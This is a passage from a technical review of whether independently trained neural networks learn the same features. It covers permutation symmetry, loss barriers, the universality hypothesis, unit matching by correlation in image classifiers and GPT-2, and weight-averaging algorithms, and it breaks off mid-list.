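# Permutation alignment as evidence that independently trained neural networks learn the same features

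## Permutation symmetry and what it means to learn the same features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its task. If someone trains the same network twice, with different starting weights and a different order of training examples, the final weights look unrelated, even though both networks perform about equally well. Part of this mismatch comes from the order of the units inside each network, which is arbitrary. After reordering the units of one network to match the other's, researchers can often average the two sets of weights and get a network that works about as well as either.

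This reordering is called permutation alignment. Its success might suggest that the two networks learned the same features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge in an image, that a network represents internally. This possibility matters most to interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by examining their internals, because an explanation of one network is much more useful if it also holds for others.

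### Why the order of the units does not matter

A hidden layer sits between a network's input and its output. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice for σ is relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation on that input. The next layer then takes weighted sums of the activations. With the incoming weights in a matrix W (one row per unit), the biases in b and the outgoing weights in V (one column per unit), the layer computes

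z = σ(Wx + b),  y = Vz.

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by P shuffles the entries of a list. Because σ acts on each unit separately, shuffling before σ gives the same result as shuffling after it. Now replace the weights by

W′ = PW,  b′ = Pb,  V′ = VPᵀ.

The output becomes VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b), since PᵀP is the identity. The new network therefore gives the same output as the old one on every input. In a deeper network, each hidden layer can be reordered independently, as long as the layer above undoes the reordering. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. They count about 10^3498 reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The random seed alone determines which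 of these equivalent versions a training run reaches.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows why this matters for averaging weights. Network A has hidden units relu(x₁) and relu(x₂) with output weights (1, −1), so it computes relu(x₁) − relu(x₂). Network B computes the same function with the units in the opposite order and output weights (−1, 1). Averaging the two networks' weights gives output weights of (0, 0), so the averaged network returns zero for every input. Its hidden units both compute relu((x₁ + x₂)/2), so they depend only on the sum of the inputs. Swapping B's two units and their output weights before averaging makes B identical to A, so the average is also A.

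Besides permuting units, one can change a relu network's weights without changing its function by multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, whereas rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped ones such as tanh. Rotations generally do change the function, because rotating before the nonlinearity gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, if a layer's weighted sums are (1, −1), relu turns them into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives two equal positive numbers. Rotating first gives (√2, 0), which relu leaves unchanged. The nonlinearity thus makes individual units special, so it makes sense to ask whether single units match across networks.

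### Loss barriers and linear connectivity

Averaging two networks picks the midpoint of a straight line between them. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the full lists of weights of two networks, and let α run from 0 to 1. The blends αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ make up the line. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along it, relative to the loss at the two ends:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ].

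Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is about zero. For A and B above, the blended network returns (2α − 1)²(x₁ − x₂) on positive inputs. At (3, 1), where the right answer is 2, it returns 0.5 a quarter of the way along the line and 0 at the midpoint. The squared error rises from 0 to 2.25 to 4, so the barrier on that input is 4 before the swap and zero after it.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "linear mode connectivity" for this property in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their barrier measure subtracts the average of the two end losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal, and in practice they counted a rise in error below 2% as no barrier. In their main experiment, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, changing only the order and random distortion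 of the training images. For every network larger than a small digit classifier, the error on the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the early part of training, which had to be 3% of training for ResNet-20 on small colour images and 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

So a barrier can arise even between networks that began with the same weights and the same numbering of units. A barrier is also poor evidence that two networks learned different things, since A and B contain exactly the same two units and still have a barrier between them.

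### The conjecture that reordering removes the barriers

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, proposed that differences in how units are numbered account for nearly all of the barrier between trained networks. They conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) belong to a set whose members' units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks. SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small random batches of data. The formal conjecture applies only to networks above some minimum width (the number of units per layer). The paper sets relu rescaling aside because SGD tends to settle on balanced weights, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering of the units.

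The restriction to SGD matters because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss solutions by other means that no reordering can linearly connect. They concluded that linear connectivity comes from the training procedure and is not a general property of the architecture. Connectivity also depends on width. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network, and found that the barrier left after reordering follows a double descent as width grows instead of shrinking steadily.

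The 2021 paper's first piece of support is a theorem about networks with one hidden layer of h relu units, d inputs and random, untrained weights. With high probability, some reordering of the hidden units keeps the blended network's output within roughly h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the blend of the two networks' outputs. The bound tightens very slowly as h grows. With five inputs, halving it takes 2^14, or 16,384, times as many units (ignoring logarithmic factors). Very wide random layers therefore become connectable even though neither network has learned anything, which is a first warning against treating connectivity as evidence of shared learning.

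The evidence from trained networks was indirect, because trying every ordering is infeasible beyond about two dozen units, even with a single hidden layer. Entezari and colleagues instead compared networks trained from different seeds with randomly reordered copies of one trained network, which satisfy the conjecture by construction. Over more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups rose and fell with width and depth in very similar ways. The conjecture predicts this, but the two groups could also have similar barriers for different reasons. A direct search for good orderings removed the barrier for some small networks trained on handwritten digits but found nothing useful for the deep image classifiers VGG and ResNet. Better reordering algorithms later succeeded on some deep networks, so the failed search was weak evidence against the conjecture. Failing to find a reordering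 never shows that none exists, as Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguished two claims that earlier discussions had conflated. Weak linear connectivity means that any two networks can be connected by some reordering, which may differ from pair to pair. Strong linear connectivity means that each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others. They judged that earlier evidence supported only the weak claim, for sufficiently wide networks. They also gave the first tentative evidence for the strong claim by showing that barriers among three aligned networks shrink as width grows.

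The difference between strong and weak connectivity matters when comparing features across several networks. Suppose unit 7 of one network matches unit 12 of a second, and unit 12 matches unit 40 of a third. A single list of features for all three requires unit 7 to match unit 40 as well. Strong connectivity comes with a consistent numbering of units across the networks, which weak connectivity does not guarantee.

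### Five meanings of "the same features"

Low loss between two networks measures performance, but "the same features" is a claim about what happens inside them. Researchers use that phrase, or similar ones, to mean at least five different things. In the definitions below, R₁ and R₂ are tables of activations for one layer in each network, with a row for every input and a column for every unit.

- Same outputs: the two networks give the same answers on the inputs that someone tests.
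- Same information up to an invertible linear map: R₂ = R₁M for some invertible matrix M. Whatever a weighted sum can read off one layer, another weighted sum can read off the other.
- Same up to a rotation: R₂ = R₁Q, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The distances and angles between the activation patterns for different inputs stay as they were.
- Same units up to reordering: R₂ = R₁P. Every unit has a partner in the other network that responds identically.
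- Same computation: the networks go through the same steps from input to output, and so they also agree on unusual inputs, unlike any they met in training.

Three more variants of the two-unit network show how these meanings differ. Suppose that ordinary inputs satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0. All five networks below then return x₁ − x₂ on every ordinary input. The last column gives their outputs on an unusual input.

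| Network | Hidden units | Output weights | Hidden layer on ordinary inputs, compared with A | Output at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x₁), relu(x₂) | (1, −1) | identical | 1 |
| B | relu(x₂), relu(x₁) | (−1, 1) | reordered | 1 |
| C | relu((x₁ − x₂)/√2), relu((x₁ + x₂)/√2) | (√2, 0) | rotated by 45 degrees | 3 |
| D | relu(x₁), relu(x₁ + x₂) | (2, −1) | invertible linear map, no rotation | 2 |
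| E | relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂ − x₁) | (1, −1) | some information lost | 3 |

If two networks' units match, the networks also match up to rotation, because a permutation is a special kind of rotation or reflection. A match up to rotation means they contain the same linear information, because every rotation is invertible. Neither converse holds, as networks C and D show. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes this hierarchy in its survey of similarity measures.

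Two networks can give equal outputs without having matching hidden layers. Network E answers every ordinary question correctly, but its units give identical activations for (3, 1) and (2, 0), while A's units give different ones. The problem is not limited to toy networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs models with close output probabilities whose internal representations are not invertible linear maps of each other. Matching hidden layers do not guarantee equal outputs either, because the final weights may differ. If A's output weights were changed to (1, 1), its hidden units would stay the same, but it would add instead of subtract. However, Klabunde and colleagues note that when two networks clearly disagree in their outputs and the final layer cannot explain the disagreement, their representations must differ at some layer.

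The linear meaning is the loosest of the three that concern a hidden layer, and it can be too loose to be useful. If someone compares layers of 2,000 units on 1,000 images, almost any two networks will count as equal, because an invertible map can nearly always turn one network's activations into the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) raises this objection and a deeper one, that training is sensitive to such maps, so two networks that differ by such a map are not equivalent in how they learn.

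Two networks that perform the same computation give the same outputs on every input, but their units need not match, because the networks could spread their intermediate results over several units in different directions. Matching responses also don't guarantee the same computation. Two units may respond alike on every image in a test set and differently on others. Even if they agreed on every possible input, they could have reached their responses by different steps, just as two sorting procedures can produce the same sorted list in different ways. Disagreement on unusual inputs therefore shows that the computations differ, while agreement only supports the claim that they are the same. Klabunde and colleagues add that agreement on ordinary data may reflect little more than easy inputs.

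If the weights and biases of two networks are equal after reordering, as with A and B, the networks match in all five senses. Real networks never meet this condition exactly, and linear connectivity does not require it. The barrier measures the loss of blended networks on whatever data the researchers chose, so a barrier of zero supports conclusions about units or computations only with further interpretation.

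In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish four levels at which networks can be alike: functional (the same input-output behaviour), algorithmic (the same steps), representational (the same information) and implementation (individual components with the same specialised job). They add that similarity at any level is usually a matter of degree.

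### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers call the idea that networks converge on the same internal structure "universality". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers, includes it as the last of three claims, all labelled speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's units, often just one unit. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation, such as assembling a circle detector from curve detectors. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Some earlier work had called this idea convergent learning.

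In terms of the five meanings, this is a demanding requirement. A feature that is a direction may line up with one unit in one network and with a mixture of units in another, so networks can share features without having matching units, especially where a network stores more features than it has units. But including circuits means that the weights between features, and therefore the computation, must also match.

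Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers with different designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They did not accept correlated units as proof that two networks had learned the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same pictures. For proof, they wanted to characterise a feature carefully in many networks and rule out lookalikes, then do the same for features in several layers and show that the same pattern of weights links them in each network.

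They thought interpretability could still be done without universality, but that it would be a different kind of work, like cell biology in a world where every species had cells with completely different parts. If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new network's features in it. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important networks and hope that these stop changing every year. The truth may also lie in between, with some lessons carrying over and others having to be learned afresh for each network.

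Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of units in GPT-2 language models have close counterparts across seeds. Months of manual work on the details of one circuit make sense if the circuit recurs. If the low-level details differ in every network, they argue, researchers would do better to work on automated methods that track higher-level representations. In either case, features that do recur would deserve study first, because they are more likely to be fundamental.

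## Matching single units by what they respond to

Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of GPT-2's units have close counterparts in copies trained from different random seeds. They used a method that dates to at least 2015, in which researchers give two networks the same inputs, record how strongly each unit responds, and look for pairs of units, one from each network, whose responses rise and fall together. This tests whether the networks contain the same units, possibly in a different order, not whether they perform the same computation.

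### From recorded responses to pairs of units

Researchers first run both networks on the same images or text and record every unit's activations. A unit in a convolutional layer has one activation for each position in the image, and each position counts as a separate observation. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) is one observation.

The next step is to correlate every unit of one network with every unit of the other. If xᵢ is the activation of unit i in the first network and yⱼ is the activation of unit j in the second, their correlation is

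Cᵢⱼ = E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢτⱼ).

Here E averages over the recorded inputs, μᵢ and νⱼ are the two units' mean activations, and σᵢ and τⱼ are their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the score independent of scale, so rescaling a ReLU unit does not change it. A correlation of 1 means that the two units respond identically apart from scale and a constant shift. At a correlation of 0.5, one unit's activation accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

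The remaining step is to pair the units, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this. Suppose the first network has units a, b and c, the second has p, q and r, and their correlations are as follows.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The simplest rule, called semi-matching, gives each unit in the first network its best partner in the second and allows partners to be reused. Units a and b both get p, c gets q, and the average correlation is 0.8. The result depends on which network one starts from, since r is left out here but would be paired with c if one started from the second network.

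A strict one-to-one pairing uses every unit exactly once. Finding the ordering π that maximises the total Σᵢ C(i, π(i)) is known as the assignment problem. Taking the highest correlations first can miss the best pairing. Here it would pair a with p and c with q, leaving b with r at 0.1, for a total of 1.7. The best of the six possible pairings is a–p, b–q and c–r, with a total of 1.9 and an average of 0.63. Unit c correlates most strongly with q, but pairing them would lower b's correlation by more than it raised c's.

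With n units there are n! possible pairings, but algorithms such as the Hungarian method find the best one in time roughly proportional to n³. They can do this because a pairing's total score is the sum of separate scores, one per pair. The loss of a blended network does not split up this way, so searching directly for the ordering with the lowest loss barrier is much harder. The best pairing is a permutation matrix, so it can also be used to reorder one network before averaging it with the other.

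In the same two networks, unit b has a counterpart above 0.5 under semi-matching but none under strict pairing. Semi-matching is the right way to test whether a response exists anywhere in the other network. Strict pairing also requires both networks to devote the same number of units to that response.

### Four image classifiers from different starting weights

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried both kinds of pairing on four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet. Each network has five convolutional layers, from conv1 (nearest the image) to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. The four networks started from different random weights and, after training on ImageNet, reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated units over the whole ImageNet validation set, comparing only units in the same layer. The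 last column of the table below is for a different test, explained later.

| Layer | Units | Units with no counterpart above 0.5 | Error when predicting one network's units from all of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

In conv1, the best correlations between paired units were close to 1 and the worst were around 0.3. Good matches became much rarer with depth, and in conv4 only about 30 of the 384 units had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Li and colleagues concluded that different networks reliably learn some features, while other features appear in one network and not in another. They repeated the pairing with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, and got similar results, with seven of the eight best pairs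 in conv1 staying the same.

Semi-matching and strict pairing mostly agreed on the units with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the strict pairs were often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, strict pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. When the researchers grouped units by their correlations, they found such cases, including one with four units for green objects in one network and three in the other.

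Matching units can also differ in how strongly they respond. In conv2, one network had a unit for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, which is usually appropriate because the next layer can compensate with larger weights.

### Shared subspaces without shared units

A unit with no counterpart might still be a combination of several units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear mapping that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. They added an L1 penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so a strong penalty leaves only a few units in each prediction. Strict pairing is the extreme case, in which each prediction uses one unit.

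In conv1, a mapping that used 4.7 units on average to predict each unit had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 when it could use all 96. In conv2, a mapping that used 2.5 units on average had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 when it could use all 256. Li and colleagues inferred that small groups of units in the two networks span similar subspaces, even though the individual units differ.

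A unit's activations over all the inputs form a vector. The weighted sums of several such vectors form a subspace, with the units as its basis vectors. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units u and v with equal variance, and the other has (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Each network's units are weighted sums of the other's, so the subspace is the same, but no unit in one network correlates above 0.71 with any unit in the other. Mixing more units lowers this maximum, since an equal mixture of k uncorrelated units correlates at 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.45 for five units. With the threshold of 0.5, the five-unit mixture would count as having no counterpart, even though it is a weighted sum of the other network's units.

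Li and colleagues described the code in the first two layers as partly local and partly slightly distributed. In a local code, a single unit represents a feature that single units in other networks also learn. In a slightly distributed code, a few units represent a feature together. They would have called the code fully distributed, with units serving as interchangeable axes, if predicting each unit had required most of the other network's layer.

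The evidence for shared subspaces covers only conv1 and conv2, and it is much weaker for conv2. With the heaviest penalty, the prediction error was about 0.5 in every layer, which is probably close to the error of a mapping that predicts nothing, so conv2's 0.392 is a modest improvement. A few conv2 units predict almost as well as the whole layer, but the whole layer does not predict well. In conv4, the error was only slightly lower without a penalty than with the heaviest one (0.478 against 0.488), and in conv5 it was slightly higher (0.484 against 0.477). Li and colleagues did not know whether those layers really differ between networks or whether the mapping had trained badly, and they left conv3 to conv5 out of the sparse analysis.

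### A stricter test on deeper networks

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of shared subspaces into a formal measure. They reasoned that the next layer only ever receives weighted sums of a layer's activations, so two groups of units that span the same subspace can pass on the same information. Take a group X of units from one network and a group Y from the other. The two groups match, within a tolerance ε, if two conditions hold:

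- every unit in X has an activation vector whose distance from the subspace spanned by Y is at most ε times the vector's own length;
- every unit in Y meets the same condition with respect to X.

The union of two matches is also a match, so there is one largest match that contains all the others. An algorithm finds it by starting with both whole layers and deleting every unit that the remaining units of the other network can't reproduce within the tolerance. Each deletion shrinks a subspace, which may push other units outside the tolerance, so the algorithm repeats this step until it has no more units to delete. The maximum matching similarity is the fraction of the two layers' units that remain.

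Wang and colleagues applied this method to several VGG and ResNet image classifiers, training five copies of each from different starting weights. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and the output, but they did not take this as a sign of shared learning. Layers near the input have few parameters per filter and receive the same images, so they can hardly differ much. Layers near the output have to be similar because both networks give mostly correct answers, and this similarity disappeared in a less accurate ImageNet network. Even in these layers, few of the matches involved small groups of units.

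The near-zero scores are partly due to the measure. For a single pair of units, a tolerance of ε = 0.5 requires a cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means) of at least √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87, which is far stricter than a correlation of 0.5. The repeated deletions can also remove partial agreement. Suppose one network's layer has the uncorrelated units u and v, and the other's has (u + v)/√2 and an unrelated unit s. The second layer can reproduce u only with an error of at least 0.71 times u's length, and the same is true of v, so at ε = 0.5 the algorithm deletes both. That leaves nothing to match the second layer's units, so it deletes them too. The similarity is then 0, even though u and v together reproduce (u + v)/√2 exactly.

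Wang and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the result. They thought that either networks learn very different representations, which would mean rethinking interpretability, or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. They also found some similarity between two untrained networks, which they attributed to both drawing their random weights from the same distribution. So neither a zero nor a nonzero score is enough to show whether two networks learned the same thing.

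The two image studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues found rough agreement in the first layers of a fairly shallow network, while Wang and colleagues looked for close agreement throughout much deeper ones. Both found little one-to-one correspondence in the middle layers.

### Five GPT-2 networks and their universal neurons

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, whose hidden units work much like those of an ordinary network. Gurnee and colleagues studied the feed-forward units in replications of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used five networks trained from different seeds at each of two sizes, GPT-2 small (36,864 units) and GPT-2 medium (98,304 units), and ran supporting experiments on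 Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. They correlated each unit with every unit in any layer of the other networks, over 100 million tokens of text.

With so many candidates, some high correlations will arise by accident, or because many directions in a layer carry roughly the same information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared each unit's best match with a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other network by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and recorded the best correlation with any of the resulting mixtures. The mixtures keep the layer's linear information but no longer correspond to single units. The score for unit i is its excess correlation,

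ϱᵢ = average over the other networks of [ best correlation with a unit − best correlation with a rotated mixture ].

The researchers called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 units (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but much higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). They speculated that universality might decline as models grow, but Pythia-160M has as many feed-forward units as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

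A unit that matched well in one of the other networks usually matched well in all of them. For each unit in GPT-2 medium, the best correlation was found in each of the four other networks, and the gap between the highest and lowest of these averaged 0.049. The average gap was larger for universal units, at 0.105, but still small compared with the threshold. Matching units also tended to be at similar depths. These results suggest that the universal units are a fairly stable set rather than a different accidental overlap for each pair of networks.

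The universal units also looked different from the rest. Most of them were inactive most of the time and occasionally responded very strongly, as one would expect of a unit that detects one specific thing. Their weights were large, which suggests that they matter, since training penalised large weights. The other units' activations (before the nonlinearity) followed roughly a bell curve, as sums of many unrelated influences would. By hand and with several hundred automated tests, Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal units into families:

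- Unigram units respond to one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. A subfamily responds to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had one.
- Previous-token units respond to what came just before, such as a comma, and are most common in layers 4–6.
- Position units depend on how far into the text the current token is.
- Syntax units respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
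- Semantic units respond to topics, such as places in Canada or medical text.

Many families contained near-duplicates. In one case, 105 units responded to the marker that opens a text. Duplicates are a problem for strict pairing because two networks may have different numbers of them. Few of the duplicates had identical weights, though. Gurnee and colleagues suggested, as one explanation, that they respond to the same frequent feature but each also responds to different rare ones. If so, units that correlate highly across networks might also share their main feature and differ in the rest.

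Some regularities across seeds could be found without matching single units. In all five GPT-2 medium networks, units that raise the predicted probability of a related set of words became more common from about the halfway point, and units that lower it outnumbered them in the last layers. The networks therefore organised their later layers similarly, even though about 99% of their units had no universal counterpart.

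### When universal units appear and what removing them does

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same excess correlation test to five GPT-2 small networks 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. They used 5 million tokens, a twentieth as many as Gurnee and colleagues, and treated each pair of networks separately instead of averaging over the other four. The share of universal units rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. The first share was already more than four fifths of the last, so most of the emergence must have happened before the first checkpoint.

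More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while the set of universal units changed more in the middle layers, particularly layers 3 to 5.

Nandan and colleagues then tested what the units do by setting their outputs to zero and measuring how much the network's predictions changed. Removing the universal units changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss, while removing the non-universal ones had little effect. They took this as evidence that universal units are core to what the network learned. The size of this contrast is doubtful, because non-universal units make up about 95% of the total and it would be surprising if GPT-2 small worked almost normally without them. The effect was also by far the largest in the first layer, so one layer may account for much of the result.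 And since universal units tend to have large weights, a fairer comparison would remove non-universal units with equally large weights. The experiment makes it plausible that universal units matter to their own network, but it does not test whether matching units play the same role in different networks.

### Larger models

The main evidence on larger models comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026). They used about 10 million tokens to compare language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Matches should be harder to find here than in the five-seed experiment, because the models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed.

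They also used a different matching rule, keeping a pair only if each unit was the other's best match and setting no minimum correlation. In the three-unit example above, this rule keeps a–p and c–q but drops b, because b's best match, p, correlates more strongly with a. They call the surviving units Rosetta Neurons, a name taken from an earlier study of image models.

The number of matching units, |R|, grew with model size according to a power law, |R| = cx^α, where x is the number of units in the model and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, the share of units that match falls as models grow. The largest models (about 2 million units) have 50 times as many units as the smallest (about 40,000) but only 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share falls by a factor of three to seven. Image models of up to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with similar exponents.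 The trend also held when Dravid and colleagues kept only units that matched across three model families.

They ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches and no trend with size, so the growth in matches doesn't come simply from having more units to choose from. Scrambling which inputs were paired between the two models also removed the trend.

Matching units also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues propose that a network has more features to represent than units, so it gives the most useful features their own units. Other networks do this for the same features, so these units match. The remaining features have to share units, and each network combines them differently.

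Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied the same question mathematically by analyzing when training forces a network's units to line up with the variables that generated its data. They proved that for a classifier with enough units, the activations in the optimal solution, as read by the final layer, match the variables only up to a linear mixture, so single units need not match across networks. Getting one variable per unit required further conditions: the number of units must equal the number of variables, the variables must follow a particular sparse distribution, activations can't be negative, and training must favor small activations. Two networks that met all of these conditions would have the same units up to reordering and scaling, and every unit would have a counterpart with a correlation of 1.

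In simulations with ten seeds per setting, nearly all the networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture. Only those with sparse variables and non-negative activations later developed a separate unit for each variable, and they did so slowly. Real networks are unlikely to have exactly as many units as there are variables in their data, so the theorem is better read as explaining what makes single units match than as predicting that they will.

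### How far the threshold and the baseline decide the answer

In the first layer of an AlexNet-style network, 83% of units have a counterpart in another network, compared with about 1% of units in GPT-2 medium. Much of the gap may be real, since early image layers mostly contain simple edge and colour detectors that almost any image classifier needs. But the two studies counted different things, so the percentages aren't comparable without adjustment.

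Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a unit universal. Nandan and colleagues repeated their count with three thresholds. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of units were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the percentage almost fivefold, a larger change than any between checkpoints. The trend over training was the same at all three thresholds, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

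The baseline matters at least as much. Li and colleagues counted raw correlations without a random baseline, so it is unclear how many of their 83% matches would have appeared between unrelated filters given the same images. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline, which guards against this problem but means that a unit's result no longer depends only on how well it matches its counterpart. If a unit's best counterpart has a correlation of 0.8 and the best rotated mixture reaches 0.35, its excess correlation is 0.45 and it fails. Another unit with a best counterpart at 0.6 and a best mixture at 0.05 passes with 0.55, despite the weaker match. A high baseline means that many directions in the other network track the same property, so a unit can fail because the other network represents that property widely. The 1–5% figure is therefore best read as the share of units that match a single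 counterpart much better than they match the best rotated mixture.

An untrained baseline, like the one Dravid and colleagues used, shows that matches come from training and not from the architecture or the matching rule. The matched units may still not respond very similarly, because two units can be each other's best match with a correlation of only 0.3.

The score also depends on the inputs, because correlation averages over whatever text or images the researchers used, and common inputs dominate that average. Two units that agree on a frequent word but disagree on rare ones can still score highly. Olah and colleagues warned of a similar problem with detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies. A low score may mean that the other network spreads the feature over several units. So the percentage of matching units can overstate how many units do the same thing and understate how many features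 the networks share.

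## Averaging networks after reordering their units

When researchers compare units one pair at a time, most units beyond the first layers of an image classifier have no close counterpart. Weight averaging seems to support the opposite conclusion. Each unit in an averaged network has the average of the weights of two units, one from each original network. If the averaged network still works, the two units may seem to have been doing the same job. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the view behind this inference, which is that separate training runs often produce essentially the same features and differ mainly in which unit has which feature.

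The inference depends on four premises:

- Reordering only renumbers the units, so any similarity that makes the average work was there beforehand.
- The averaged network performs well because its units still do what the original units did.
- Averaging two units with different jobs gives a unit that does neither job, and enough such units would ruin the network.
- Two units that do the same job on the researchers' data represent the same feature.

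The detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies already show that the last premise can fail. Averaging experiments mainly test whether averaged units keep their original functions and whether a unit that mixes two functions is useless.

### Three ways to choose the order

In Git Re-Basin, Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three algorithms that leave network A unchanged and reorder the units of network B to align it with A.

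Activation matching is close to the pairing by correlation that Li and colleagues used. Let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the lists of activations in one layer of A and of B on input x. The algorithm chooses the permutation matrix P that minimises

Σ over inputs x of ‖z_A(x) − P z_B(x)‖².

Reordering doesn't change the length of either list, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the sum of the products of paired activations, which is again the assignment problem. The algorithm treats each layer separately and needs only one pass over the training data. Using correlations instead of raw products worked equally well.

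Weight matching uses no data. If two units in the first hidden layer have the same incoming weights and bias, they compute the same thing. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore looked for the reordering π that brings the two full lists of weights closest together:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖² over all reorderings π.

Units with quite different weights can also respond alike on real data. Bürgin and colleagues give the example of a unit that receives no input from one pixel but can recover that pixel's brightness from other, correlated pixels. Weight matching can miss such pairs of units, which activation matching would find.

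In a network with one hidden layer, weight matching is again an ordinary assignment problem. With two or more hidden layers it is much harder, because reordering the units of either of two adjacent hidden layers rearranges the weights between them. How well a unit of B fits a given position therefore depends on the order of the units in the neighbouring hidden layers, and the total score no longer splits into a separate score for each unit.

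Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, a standard example of which is placing factories on sites when the cost depends on how many goods flow between each pair of factories and how far apart their sites are. They turned any such problem into a pair of weight tables, then added a large number to the diagonal of one table and subtracted it from the diagonal of the other. This forces the best solution to reorder rows and columns in the same way, so matching the weights exactly also solves the original assignment problem.

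They therefore used an approximation that works one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their original order and go through the hidden layers in random order.
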